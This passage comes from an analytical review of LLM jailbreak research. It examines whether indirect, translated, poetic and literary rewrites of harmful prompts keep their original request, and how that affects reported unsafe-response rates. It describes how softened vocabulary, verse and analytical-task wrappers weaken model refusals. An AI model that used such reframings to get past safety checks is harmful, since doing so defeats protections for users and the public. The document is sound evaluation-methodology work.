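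Softening a prompt can also remove the asker's stated purpose while leaving the task unchanged. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) isolates this change by writing each task in three versions (benign, dual-use and malicious) with the same subject and level of detail. Human annotators agreed almost unanimously that the versions conveyed the intended purposes. If a rewrite moves a prompt from malicious to dual-use, a check that compares only the tasks would pass it, even though a model might be right to answer part of the new prompt.

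### How much of the fall comes from drift

Indirect phrasing halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate, from 14.9% to 7.3%. Drift could be the reason, because a judge that compares responses with the seed will usually mark an answer to a softened question as safe. The drift formula limits how much it can explain. Suppose that none of the drifted prompts got an unsafe answer. All the unsafe answers then belong to the 82.4% that kept the request, and the rate on those valid items is

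$$a = \frac{7.3\%}{0.824} \approx 8.9\%$$

Zhou and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it uses only their published figures. If the preservation rating is right, the rate could be at most 8.9%, because any unsafe answers to drifted prompts would lower it. That is still far below 14.9%. Drift accounts for at most 1.6 points of the 7.6-point fall, or about a fifth.

For DeepSeek-V3, the same correction raises the indirect rate from 6.8% to 8.2%. The rate with the original wording is 18.9%, so drift again explains little of the difference. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correction raises the indirect rate from 10.8% to 13.1%, compared with 15.1% for the original wording, so drift could account for about half of the difference.

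The comparison assumes that the 65 seeds whose indirect versions drifted were typical. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55 seeds unsafely in the original wording. The fall would disappear on the valid items only if at least 28 of those 55 were among the 65. That would make the unsafe rate on the 65 seeds 43%, compared with 15% overall, which seems unlikely.

The preservation rating is the less reliable part of the evidence. Drift could explain the whole fall on Gemini 2.5 Pro only if just 49% of the indirect prompts kept the request. Zhu (2025) reported rates that low in *HarmTransform*, where DeepSeek-V3 made 100 harmful requests less explicit. Preservation ranged from 37% to 77%, depending on the procedure, and some rewrites had become entirely harmless questions. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the indirect prompts for Zhou and colleagues, though with different instructions. Zhu's rates are uncertain too,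 because DeepSeek-V3 rated its own rewrites.

If drift wasn't the main cause, the rates fell for some other reason, which probably differed between models. DeepSeek-V3 refused more often when the request was indirect (85.7% against 77.3%), so much of its fall came from refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often (61.6% against 71.4%). If no response was both a refusal and unsafe, then 31% of its replies to indirect prompts were neither, up from 14%, which means it was answering without the harmful detail. A question can preserve the request and still invite a general reply. The test also cut off every response at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, which may have ended some answers before they reached the specifics.

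Drift had little effect on the combined rates. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the rewrites that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rated as preserving the meaning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined rate fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, or from 103 seeds to 96. The rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 didn't change. This is good evidence that drift didn't cause the effect, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated both preservation and safety, and if it misread a rewrite the same way both times, the filter wouldn't remove the error.

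The forms are also less varied than they look, because the same translation tools produced the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language prompts. The indirect versions did not come from those tools, and on their own they added new failures for 4.6% of seeds on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.1% on GPT-4o-mini and 1.1% on DeepSeek-V3.

### Whether unchecked drift inflated earlier results

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why their translated prompts were much less effective than those in the 2023 studies. Newer models handle translated requests more safely, and the earlier studies did not check that rewriting had kept the harmful intent, which "inflates apparent success when uncontrolled".

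Their own data seem to show the reverse. The form with the most drift had a lower unsafe rate than the original on three of the five models. Removing drifted prompts hardly changed the combined rates, which should have fallen noticeably if drift inflated success.

Both can be true, because the direction of the error depends on the judge. With a loose judge, which counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a success, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate would have been 28.6% on the original prompts and 38.4% on the indirect ones. With the strict judge, the rates for the same responses were 14.9% and 7.3%. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and both GPT models would also have risen with the loose judge. So the claim about inflation holds for tests with loose judges, but Zhou and colleagues used a strict one.

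It is a rather poor fit for the two earlier studies they name, since Deng and colleagues had a sample of their translations checked and Yong and colleagues labelled the replies by hand. Neither study used indirect framing, the form with the most drift. If 93.8% of translations keep the request, as in the Chinese set, drift can add at most 6.2 percentage points to a success rate. Machine translation into Zulu or Hmong probably kept the request less often, but nobody has measured how much less.

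A test of newer models provides better support. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) sent 1,836 reworded prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model appeared to refuse the seed prompt but comply with the reworded version. Human reviewers confirmed that the rewording was faithful to the seed and the model had actually complied in only 19 of these cases (6.1%).

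That figure combines drift with misjudged responses, so it doesn't show how much drift alone added. The reviewers also didn't require rewordings to preserve the original request. In an example that Moshood and colleagues treat as a valid failure, the rewording changed which ethnic group the request was about, so an answer to one version wouldn't answer the other.

Success rates can also be high when the judge penalizes drift. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) scored responses against the original intent and still reported that less explicit wording raised the average success rate on AdvBench requests from 3.9% to 87.5% across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewrites and judged the responses, so the exact figure needs an independent check.

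### Tests in which indirect wording weakened refusals

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) checked the rewrites more carefully and found a large increase in compliance with indirect phrasing. The study put each of 647 harmful requests into indirect, direct and blunt versions and sent each version to Gemma-4-31B eight times. A version counted as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct and 12 of the blunt.

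Karne describes this as a 28-fold difference from wording alone, but the blunt versions can state outright that the asker means harm or is breaking the law, which changes the apparent purpose and makes refusal easier. Gemma answered 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording and 340 when they were softened. That increase of a little under sixfold is a fairer measure of softening's effect on an ordinary test prompt.

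Drift doesn't explain that increase well, because a model could hardly give usable answers to hundreds of the original requests if the softer prompts no longer contained them. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. Two automatic graders compared those answers with the original requests, and both found a harmful answer to 297 of the requests (86%). Two people also read 200 of the answers alongside the original requests and judged almost all of them usable for what had been requested.

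Karne's result and the fall on Gemini 2.5 Pro aren't directly comparable. Karne allowed eight attempts with more random sampling and twice as many tokens per answer, and used a newer model to write the prompts. Any of these could have raised Karne's rate.

Grammar alone may account for part of the effect. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and tested 16 models, with ten attempts per prompt. The conditional form was the most successful on every model, raising the success rate by 15 points for Tülu 3 70B and by 71 for Apertus 8B. The researchers inspected samples by hand for linguistic correctness, but that doesn't establish that the rewrites kept the meaning of the original requests.

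They also ran an experiment that rules out drift, because it left the prompts unchanged. Inside the small model Gemma 2 2B, they found a signal that responds to commands, and strengthened it while the model read harmful prompts in other grammatical forms. The model then refused every harmful prompt it had previously answered. Strengthening random signals made it refuse only 18% of them. But strengthening the command signal also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless prompts it had previously answered, so part of the effect is a general increase in refusals.

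### Preservation rates side by side

Few paraphrase tests have a published preservation rate. The table lists those that do. For comparison, it also includes *VEILED-SH* and *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, which paraphrases prompts outside safety testing.

| Study | Kind of rewrite | Who judged | Preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Paraphrase, translation, mixed language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% to 94% |
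| Zhou and colleagues | Indirect question | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% |
| Zhu | Less explicit request | DeepSeek-V3, which also wrote them | 37% to 77% |
| Karne | Three levels of directness | Two people, 100 sets | 97% and 100% |
| *VEILED-SH* | Forum post adapted to another setting | Two of its authors | 90%, severity only |
| *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* | Paraphrase | Two people | 91% and 95% |

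The human and model judges applied different criteria. Karne asked people whether the versions had the same target and sought the same kind of help, and a vaguer prompt can pass that test. The two models that first screened the rewrites had stricter instructions, which required an answer to either prompt to satisfy the other.

Karne's rates also describe the prompts after failed rewrites were redone. Of the 647 sets, 242 needed more than one attempt before both models approved the intent and the order of directness. Another 67 requests dropped out, some because the rewriting model refused them and others because no distinct softer or blunter version was possible. A tester who uses each model's first attempt should expect a lower rate.

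Automatic screening can miss many failures even when its limits are strict. *VEILED-SH* excluded any rewriting model that changed the severity of more than 5% of posts, according to an automated judge. Three models passed, but human reviewers found a failure rate of twice that limit in the models' rewrites.

Zhou and colleagues call the 82.4% figure for indirect questions approximate, and nobody has yet published a human check of it. One person could compare all 370 indirect prompts with their seeds in about 12 hours, at two minutes a pair.

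## Verse and other literary rewriting

A poem can make a request as indirectly as a hypothetical question can. It also tends to add imagery, drop technical terms and run several times as long as its seed, and any of these can change the request. The best-known test of verse reported a very large effect on refusals, so it matters how much of that effect could be due to changes in meaning.

### From 8% to 43%

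Bisconti and colleagues ran two experiments on 25 models from nine providers. For the first, they wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian, each a short scene ending in one explicit instruction. For the second, DeepSeek-R1 turned the 1,200 public AILuminate prompts into verse, one attempt per prompt, with five of the handwritten poems as style examples. Each model answered the original prompts and the poems, producing about 60,000 responses. The table shows the share of responses that the judges marked unsafe for nine of the models.

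| Model | 1,200 seeds | 1,200 poems | 20 handwritten poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.81% | 76.71% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.15% | 66.73% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.93% | 55.44% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.14% | 43.44% | 70% |
| Grok 4 | 16.04% | 34.40% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82% | 8.94% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 1.10% | 6.14% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.01% | 5.45% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27% | 0.60% | 10% |
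| All 25 models | 8.08% | 43.07% | 62% |

The paper's text sometimes disagrees with its tables. It reports rates of 45% to 55% for the Claude models on the handwritten poems, but the table gives 10% to 45%. It also reports higher rates under verse for every kind of model tested, although Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate on the 1,200 poems than on the seeds. The introduction puts the largest increase at three times the plain rate, and the abstract puts it at 18 times. The abstract is closer, since Qwen3-Max's rate rose nearly nineteenfold.

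Bisconti and colleagues report no rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so the 62% rate for the handwritten poems doesn't measure the effect of verse. Rates for individual poems ranged from 24% to 84%. The poems with the highest rates concern computer intrusion. Models may also answer plain questions on this subject, since people who defend networks ask such questions.

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, Icaro Lab, gives some indication of what the missing baseline might be. The researchers labelled by hand the responses of one model, Qwen3-14B, to 20 matched pairs of poems and prose prompts in the same four areas of risk. The model responded unsafely to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions. Twenty pairs and one small model are too few to rule out a large effect of verse. But a high rate of unsafe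 responses to poems means little unless the same requests have also been tested in prose.

The experiment with 1,200 poems does have a baseline, and the argument about changed meaning is really about its rise from 8.08% to 43.07%.

### What the testers checked

After the rewriting, Bisconti and colleagues checked each poem against AILuminate's hazard categories and the broader systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They discarded the poems that no longer fit their original category, under 1% of the total. The second check adds little because the systemic risks are so broad. Seven of the 12 hazard categories, from defamation to suicide and self-harm, fall under "harmful manipulation", so a poem that stayed in its hazard category would almost always pass the second check too.

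Neither check compares the requests themselves, and Bisconti and colleagues give no rate for the drift that they call minor.

Bisconti and colleagues concentrated their human annotation on the responses, with five annotators giving 2,100 labels to 600 of them. They describe the annotators' agreement with the judge models as strong. They promise a 5% sample in the introduction, but 600 is 1% of 60,000. The labels are evidence that the judge models classified responses sensibly, but they don't show whether the poems matched their seeds.

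The paper doesn't specify whether the judge models saw the seed, the poem or only the response, a choice that greatly changed the scores in Hong and colleagues' tests. The criterion of compliant engagement, which a response can meet without any harmful content, is also open to interpretation. One of the sample unsafe responses gives a multi-step protocol for entering a "veiled sanctum", which may be a usable answer in figurative language or may be a continuation of the poem. The lab removed this criterion for its next study, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), which hides requests in short stories.

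Bisconti and colleagues argue that their labelling, if anything, undercounted unsafe responses. Their judges marked 8.08% of responses to the plain prompts as unsafe, while MLCommons had reported 20.11% for its own plain prompts. But MLCommons tested a different set of models, which could account for the gap. Bisconti and colleagues also cite evidence that model judges exaggerate the share of unsafe responses, which counts against their view that the published rates are probably a lower bound.

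### How much drift the rise would need

Suppose verse had no effect on refusals at all. Valid poems would then get unsafe responses 8.08% of the time, like their seeds, and the whole rise would come from poems that had lost or changed the request. The drift formula then gives the share of drifted poems:

$$1-v = \frac{r-a}{f-a} = \frac{43.07-8.08}{f-8.08}$$

where f is the unsafe rate on the drifted poems, in per cent. If the judges marked every response to a drifted poem as unsafe, 38% of the poems would have to have drifted. If they marked half, the figure is 83%. If they marked less than 43%, drift couldn't produce the rise even if it affected every poem.

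This calculation uses the paper's rates but does not appear in the paper. It assumes the drifted poems came from typical seeds and that the judges were equally accurate on responses to prose and to verse. It also treats the 25 models as one average model, which favors the drift explanation.

All the models received the same poems, so the share that drifted is the same for all of them. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of unsafe responses rose from 8.81% to 76.71%. For drift alone to explain that rise, at least 74% of the poems, or about 890 of the 1,200, must have drifted, even if the judges marked every DeepSeek response to those poems unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the same 890 poems, and the judges marked at most 7 of its responses unsafe. Drift could still explain both results if Haiku refused or misread nearly everything in verse, but that is a strong assumption.

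Drift could still account for part of the rise. The next table uses the same formula to show what the average rate on valid poems would be under different assumptions.

| Share of poems that drifted | Judges mark all responses to them unsafe | Judges mark half unsafe | Judges mark none unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 42% | 48% |
| 20% | 29% | 41% | 54% |
| 40% | 5% | 38% | 72% |

The closest measured rate comes from the test by Zhou and colleagues, in which about 18% of indirect questions lost the seed's intent. If the same share of poems lost it, the rate on valid poems would be between 31% and 52%. Even 31% is nearly four times the rate on the seeds.

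So softened or vague poems are unlikely to explain the result. The calculation is weaker evidence against poems that request something worse than their seeds, because the judges could well mark most responses to those as unsafe. Bisconti and colleagues write that they instructed DeepSeek-R1 not to enrich the harmful content. Sorokoletova and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 AILuminate prompts into verse, and may have produced or reused the same poems. In their published instructions, they tell the model to preserve the original intent, but also to write poems that seek practical guidance.

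Suppose a seed asks, *Is it fine to serve raw cookie dough at a party?* A poem that seeks practical guidance might instead ask how to make and serve it. A model can answer the seed helpfully by advising against it, but any helpful answer to the poem provides the method. If an instruction to the rewriting model caused this change, it could affect most of the poems, and a figure of 74% would no longer be far-fetched.

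A tester can control for this by restating each poem's request in plain prose and sending that version as well. If models refuse the restatement but answer the poem, verse weakened the refusal, even if the poem had changed the original seed's request. If they answer both, the change in the request explains why they answered the poem.

Meaning drift may also differ between subjects, because some kinds of request are harder to put into verse than others. The unsafe rate rose by 44.71 points for privacy prompts and 24.64 points for sexual content. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that different refusal mechanisms protect different categories, and they may be right. But without knowing what share of prompts kept their meaning in each category, nobody can say how much of the 20-point difference comes from the models rather than from drift.

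### Rhyme, vocabulary and length

Even if every poem kept its request, rewriting prompts as verse would still change several things at once. Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these changes with an ablation study, which removes or adds one component at a time. They tested only Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe responses to 10.44% of the prose prompts and 46.92% of the poems.

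They took 30 pairs from this set. They removed devices such as alliteration, rhyme, metre and imagery from poems that had received unsafe responses, and added them to prose that the model had handled safely. On average, changing one device flipped the safety label about 16% of the time in either direction. For instance, removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 unsafe responses into refusals, and adding it turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe responses.

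In those seven cases, however, rhyme itself didn't seem to be the cause. To make the lines rhyme, they had replaced words that typically trigger refusals with milder synonyms. They then moved the harmful terms out of the prose versions and into the poems, which changed the safety labels. Swapping in moderately neutral terms did not. They concluded that no single poetic device is necessary or sufficient, and that these prompts work through a combination of irregular style and softened vocabulary.

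The evidence is thin, since it comes from 30 pairs and one model and includes no count for the vocabulary swap. It also lacks a flip rate for edits that change neither the poetic devices nor the sensitive words, so some of the 16% may be borderline responses that any edit would have flipped. Still, the seven rhyme cases are a useful warning, because anyone who had stopped at the first result would have reported that rhyme weakens refusals.

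Length may also explain the poems' success. They were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts, and extra lines can bury a request or add detail to it without being poetic. Testing a prose version padded to the same length would help separate the effect of length from that of verse. In *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, Queiroz (2025) raised a broader form of this objection to the original poetry study, arguing that the success might come from verse or just from prompts that were more complex or more novel than usual. Queiroz proposed testing experimental prose, with broken syntax and digressions but no verse, and suspected that it might work even better.

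Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each new word of a response draws on earlier words. A simple classifier trained on these patterns could tell poems from prose 98.5% of the time. Within either format, it correctly predicted whether the response would be unsafe only about two-thirds of the time. They infer that the model recognizes poems and that its failure to refuse has another cause.

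The first part is not very surprising, given how different the texts look. Punctuation, which included line breaks, was among the strongest clues to the format. The second part does not settle whether the poems kept their meaning. If some poems had lost their requests, the model could respond safely to them for that reason alone, and the classifier was never trained to tell those poems from the ones the model refused.

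### When a word belongs to the request

If the main effect of verse is to replace explicit words, the ablation study leaves it unclear whether verse changes the style of a request or the request itself.

There is a strong case for treating softened vocabulary as a change of style. Someone who wants a harmful answer will use a euphemism to get it, and the answer is just as useful. If a model refuses a request until one alarming word is removed and then answers it in full, its refusal depended on that word. Galisai and colleagues argue that a safe model should refuse because it recognizes what the user is trying to obtain, not because the wording resembles known dangerous prompts. Sorokoletova and colleagues treat avoiding explicit terms as part of the attack, and Golchin and Wetter's very high success rates with less explicit wording also support this view. On this view, a reviewer who rejects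 every poem with softened vocabulary would remove the cases that expose the weakness the test is meant to find.

A poem that avoids the explicit words in a request can change what it asks, because those words are often the ones that specify it. For example, the seed prompt *How do I feed a sourdough starter?* could become a poem that asks how to nourish "the living thing in the jar that lifts the dark loaf". Any baker would recognize the starter, and a full answer to either prompt would answer the other. But if the poem asks for "the secret that makes bread rise", an explanation of baker's yeast would answer it without helping the person with the starter.

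A literary rewrite can keep a request but lose the words that show its purpose. *How do I copy the bakery's secret recipe without the owner finding out?* could become a poem about an apprentice who longs to learn the master's loaf. The recipe is the same, so an answer to the poem might serve the person who asked the original question. But the poem no longer mentions deceiving anyone, which was the reason to refuse. A model that helps the apprentice may have been fooled, or it may have responded sensibly to the prompt it was given. Checking that the request is preserved doesn't settle which, so the tester has to decide beforehand whether the rewrite must also keep any stated malice.

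The test is whether a reader can recover the missing content from the rest of the poem, not how alarming a word is. Recovery isn't guaranteed. In one of Sorokoletova and colleagues' examples, removing the technical terms from a prompt affected whether their annotation models recognized the harmful request, even though the response's safety label stayed the same.

The effects of verse and vocabulary can be separated by crossing them:

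| | Explicit terms | Softened terms |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The seed | Shows the effect of vocabulary |
| Verse | Shows the effect of verse | The usual adversarial poem |

The headline figures for poetry compare prose in the original wording with verse in softened wording, so they mix the effect of verse with the effect of vocabulary. Sorokoletova and colleagues' vocabulary swap roughly tested the other two combinations on 30 pairs, and the results suggested that vocabulary mattered more. If softened prose got as many unsafe responses as softened verse on a larger set, the poems would still have exposed a real weakness in the models, but one that had little to do with poetry. Reviewers would also know to check the softened terms for lost meaning, since a request is most likely to lose its specifics there.

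### Literary rewrites that add a task

Galisai and colleagues' *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* extends the idea to styles other than verse and to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It contains 7,047 prompts in five styles: a science-fiction tale, bureaucratic language, a fragmented text, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Across 31 models, the judges marked 3.84% of responses to the original AILuminate prompts as unsafe, compared with 55.14% for the rewritten ones. The rate was lowest for the memoir (36.83%) and highest for the theological debate (64.68%).

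The abstract gives an overall rate of 55.75%. This average can't include the original prompts, because their 3.84% rate would pull it below 55.14%. The difference is small, but 55.14% is the figure to compare with the baseline.

These prompts also change more than the style. DeepSeek-V3.2 first rewrote each request, and a fixed template was then added to instruct the tested model to interpret, translate or analyse the result and produce something like a set of instructions. This turns a direct request for harmful help into a request to analyse a text in which that help is hidden. Galisai and colleagues did this deliberately to test whether a demanding intellectual task distracts a model from the harm, but the 51-point gap therefore can't be attributed to style alone. Giving the models the same analytical task with the request in plain words would show how much the task contributes, much as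 putting an unencoded request inside a cipher's wrapper shows how much the wrapper contributes.

The added task also makes it harder to judge whether the request has been preserved. An essay on the theology of the passage might be a fair answer to the prompt but no help with the seed. DeepSeek-V3.2 may also have added details to the passage that were not in the seed, and a model that summarizes the passage faithfully will then seem to have supplied them.

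Galisai and colleagues say they kept the harmful goal fixed and preserved its hazard label. Neither their account of the method nor their appendices describe comparing individual prompts with their seeds. The appendices reproduce the judges' instructions. The judges saw only the response and were told to choose "unsafe" when uncertain. A harmful response therefore counted as unsafe even if it answered a different request from the seed, while a plainly harmless response to a softened prompt probably did not.

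The earlier calculation gives a stricter result here. Drift alone could explain the gap only if at least 53% of the rewritten prompts had lost or changed the request and the judges marked every response to them unsafe. If the judges marked only half of those responses unsafe, no amount of drift could explain it. The added task is a more serious alternative explanation than drift.

Another objection is that the same model had several roles. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the prompts, served as one of three judges and was one of the tested models. DeepSeek-R1 had all three roles in the poetry study, which Queiroz criticizes as circular. This is a fair criticism of the design, but there is no obvious sign that the overlap distorted the ranking. DeepSeek-R1's unsafe rate on the poems it had written was 67.57%, slightly lower than the rates of the two other DeepSeek models. A bias shared by the judges and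 the rewriter would be harder to detect because it could raise the rates of all 25 models together.

Drift in meaning can't easily explain the differences between models either, because every model is supposed to get the same prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe responses to 9.2% of the rewritten prompts, and Gemini 3 Flash to 81.0%. Differences between the models must account for most of that gap, whether some models recognize harm better, are generally reluctant to engage with strange prompts, or fail to understand the request.

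### Whether smaller models understood the poems

Bisconti and colleagues found that some small models had lower unsafe rates than larger ones from the same company. On the 1,200 poems, the rate was 1.47% for GPT-5 Nano, 3.73% for GPT-5 Mini and 6.14% for GPT-5. The researchers suggest three possible reasons. Small models may fail to decode the metaphors and so miss the harmful request. They may have been trained on less literature, so verse disrupts their safety behaviour less. Or they may refuse when a prompt looks odd.

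If the first reason is right, those low scores measure comprehension, not safety. But the pattern is inconsistent. On the same poems, gpt-oss-20b had a higher unsafe rate than gpt-oss-120b (23.26% against 8.94%), and Qwen3-32B had a higher rate than Qwen3-Max. Bisconti and colleagues mention the Grok family as another example of the trend, yet Grok 4 Fast did worse than Grok 4 on both sets of poems. Being small also doesn't generally prevent a model from reading this kind of verse, since Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to nearly half of the poems in the ablation study's dataset.

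Results from other literary styles don't support the pattern either. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues found that model size had no substantial effect when they hid requests in stories. In the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4, but Claude Haiku 4.5, with 25.5%, did worse than the larger Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Haiku 4.5 was tested in both studies and gave unsafe responses to 0.60% of the poems and 25.5% of the humanities prompts. It may have missed the requests in the poems but found them when a prompt told it to look for a hidden meaning. It may also have recognized the poems as attacks, or been less wary of an academic exercise. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so their scores can't show which explanation is right.

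Responses could help show whether the meaning survived the rewriting, if studies reported refusals that name the harmful subject separately from vague remarks about imagery. Harmless verse would also be a useful control, as harmless encoded prompts are in tests that use ciphers.

### A check on a hundred pairs

Bisconti and colleagues withheld their poems for safety reasons. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* called for the release of the data. Queiroz complained that outsiders couldn't audit the poems and that the effect still needed independent replication. The follow-up studies of tales, humanities prompts and poetic devices don't provide this, since they come from the same lab. Other researchers can write their own poems from the public AILuminate seeds, but that would test the effect of verse in general, not whether the original 1,200 poems preserved the meaning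 of the requests they were based on.

The lab could answer that last question without publishing any of the poems. Two reviewers could read a random sample of 100 pairs, separately and without seeing any responses, and publish only their ratings and how often they agreed. If they found that 20 of the 100 poems had drifted, the share among all 1,200 would probably lie between 13% and 29%, clearly below the 38% required even on the most generous assumptions. At two minutes a pair, each reviewer would spend less than three and a half hours reading. They would also have to record whether the request in each drifted poem is for more or less than the request in its seed.
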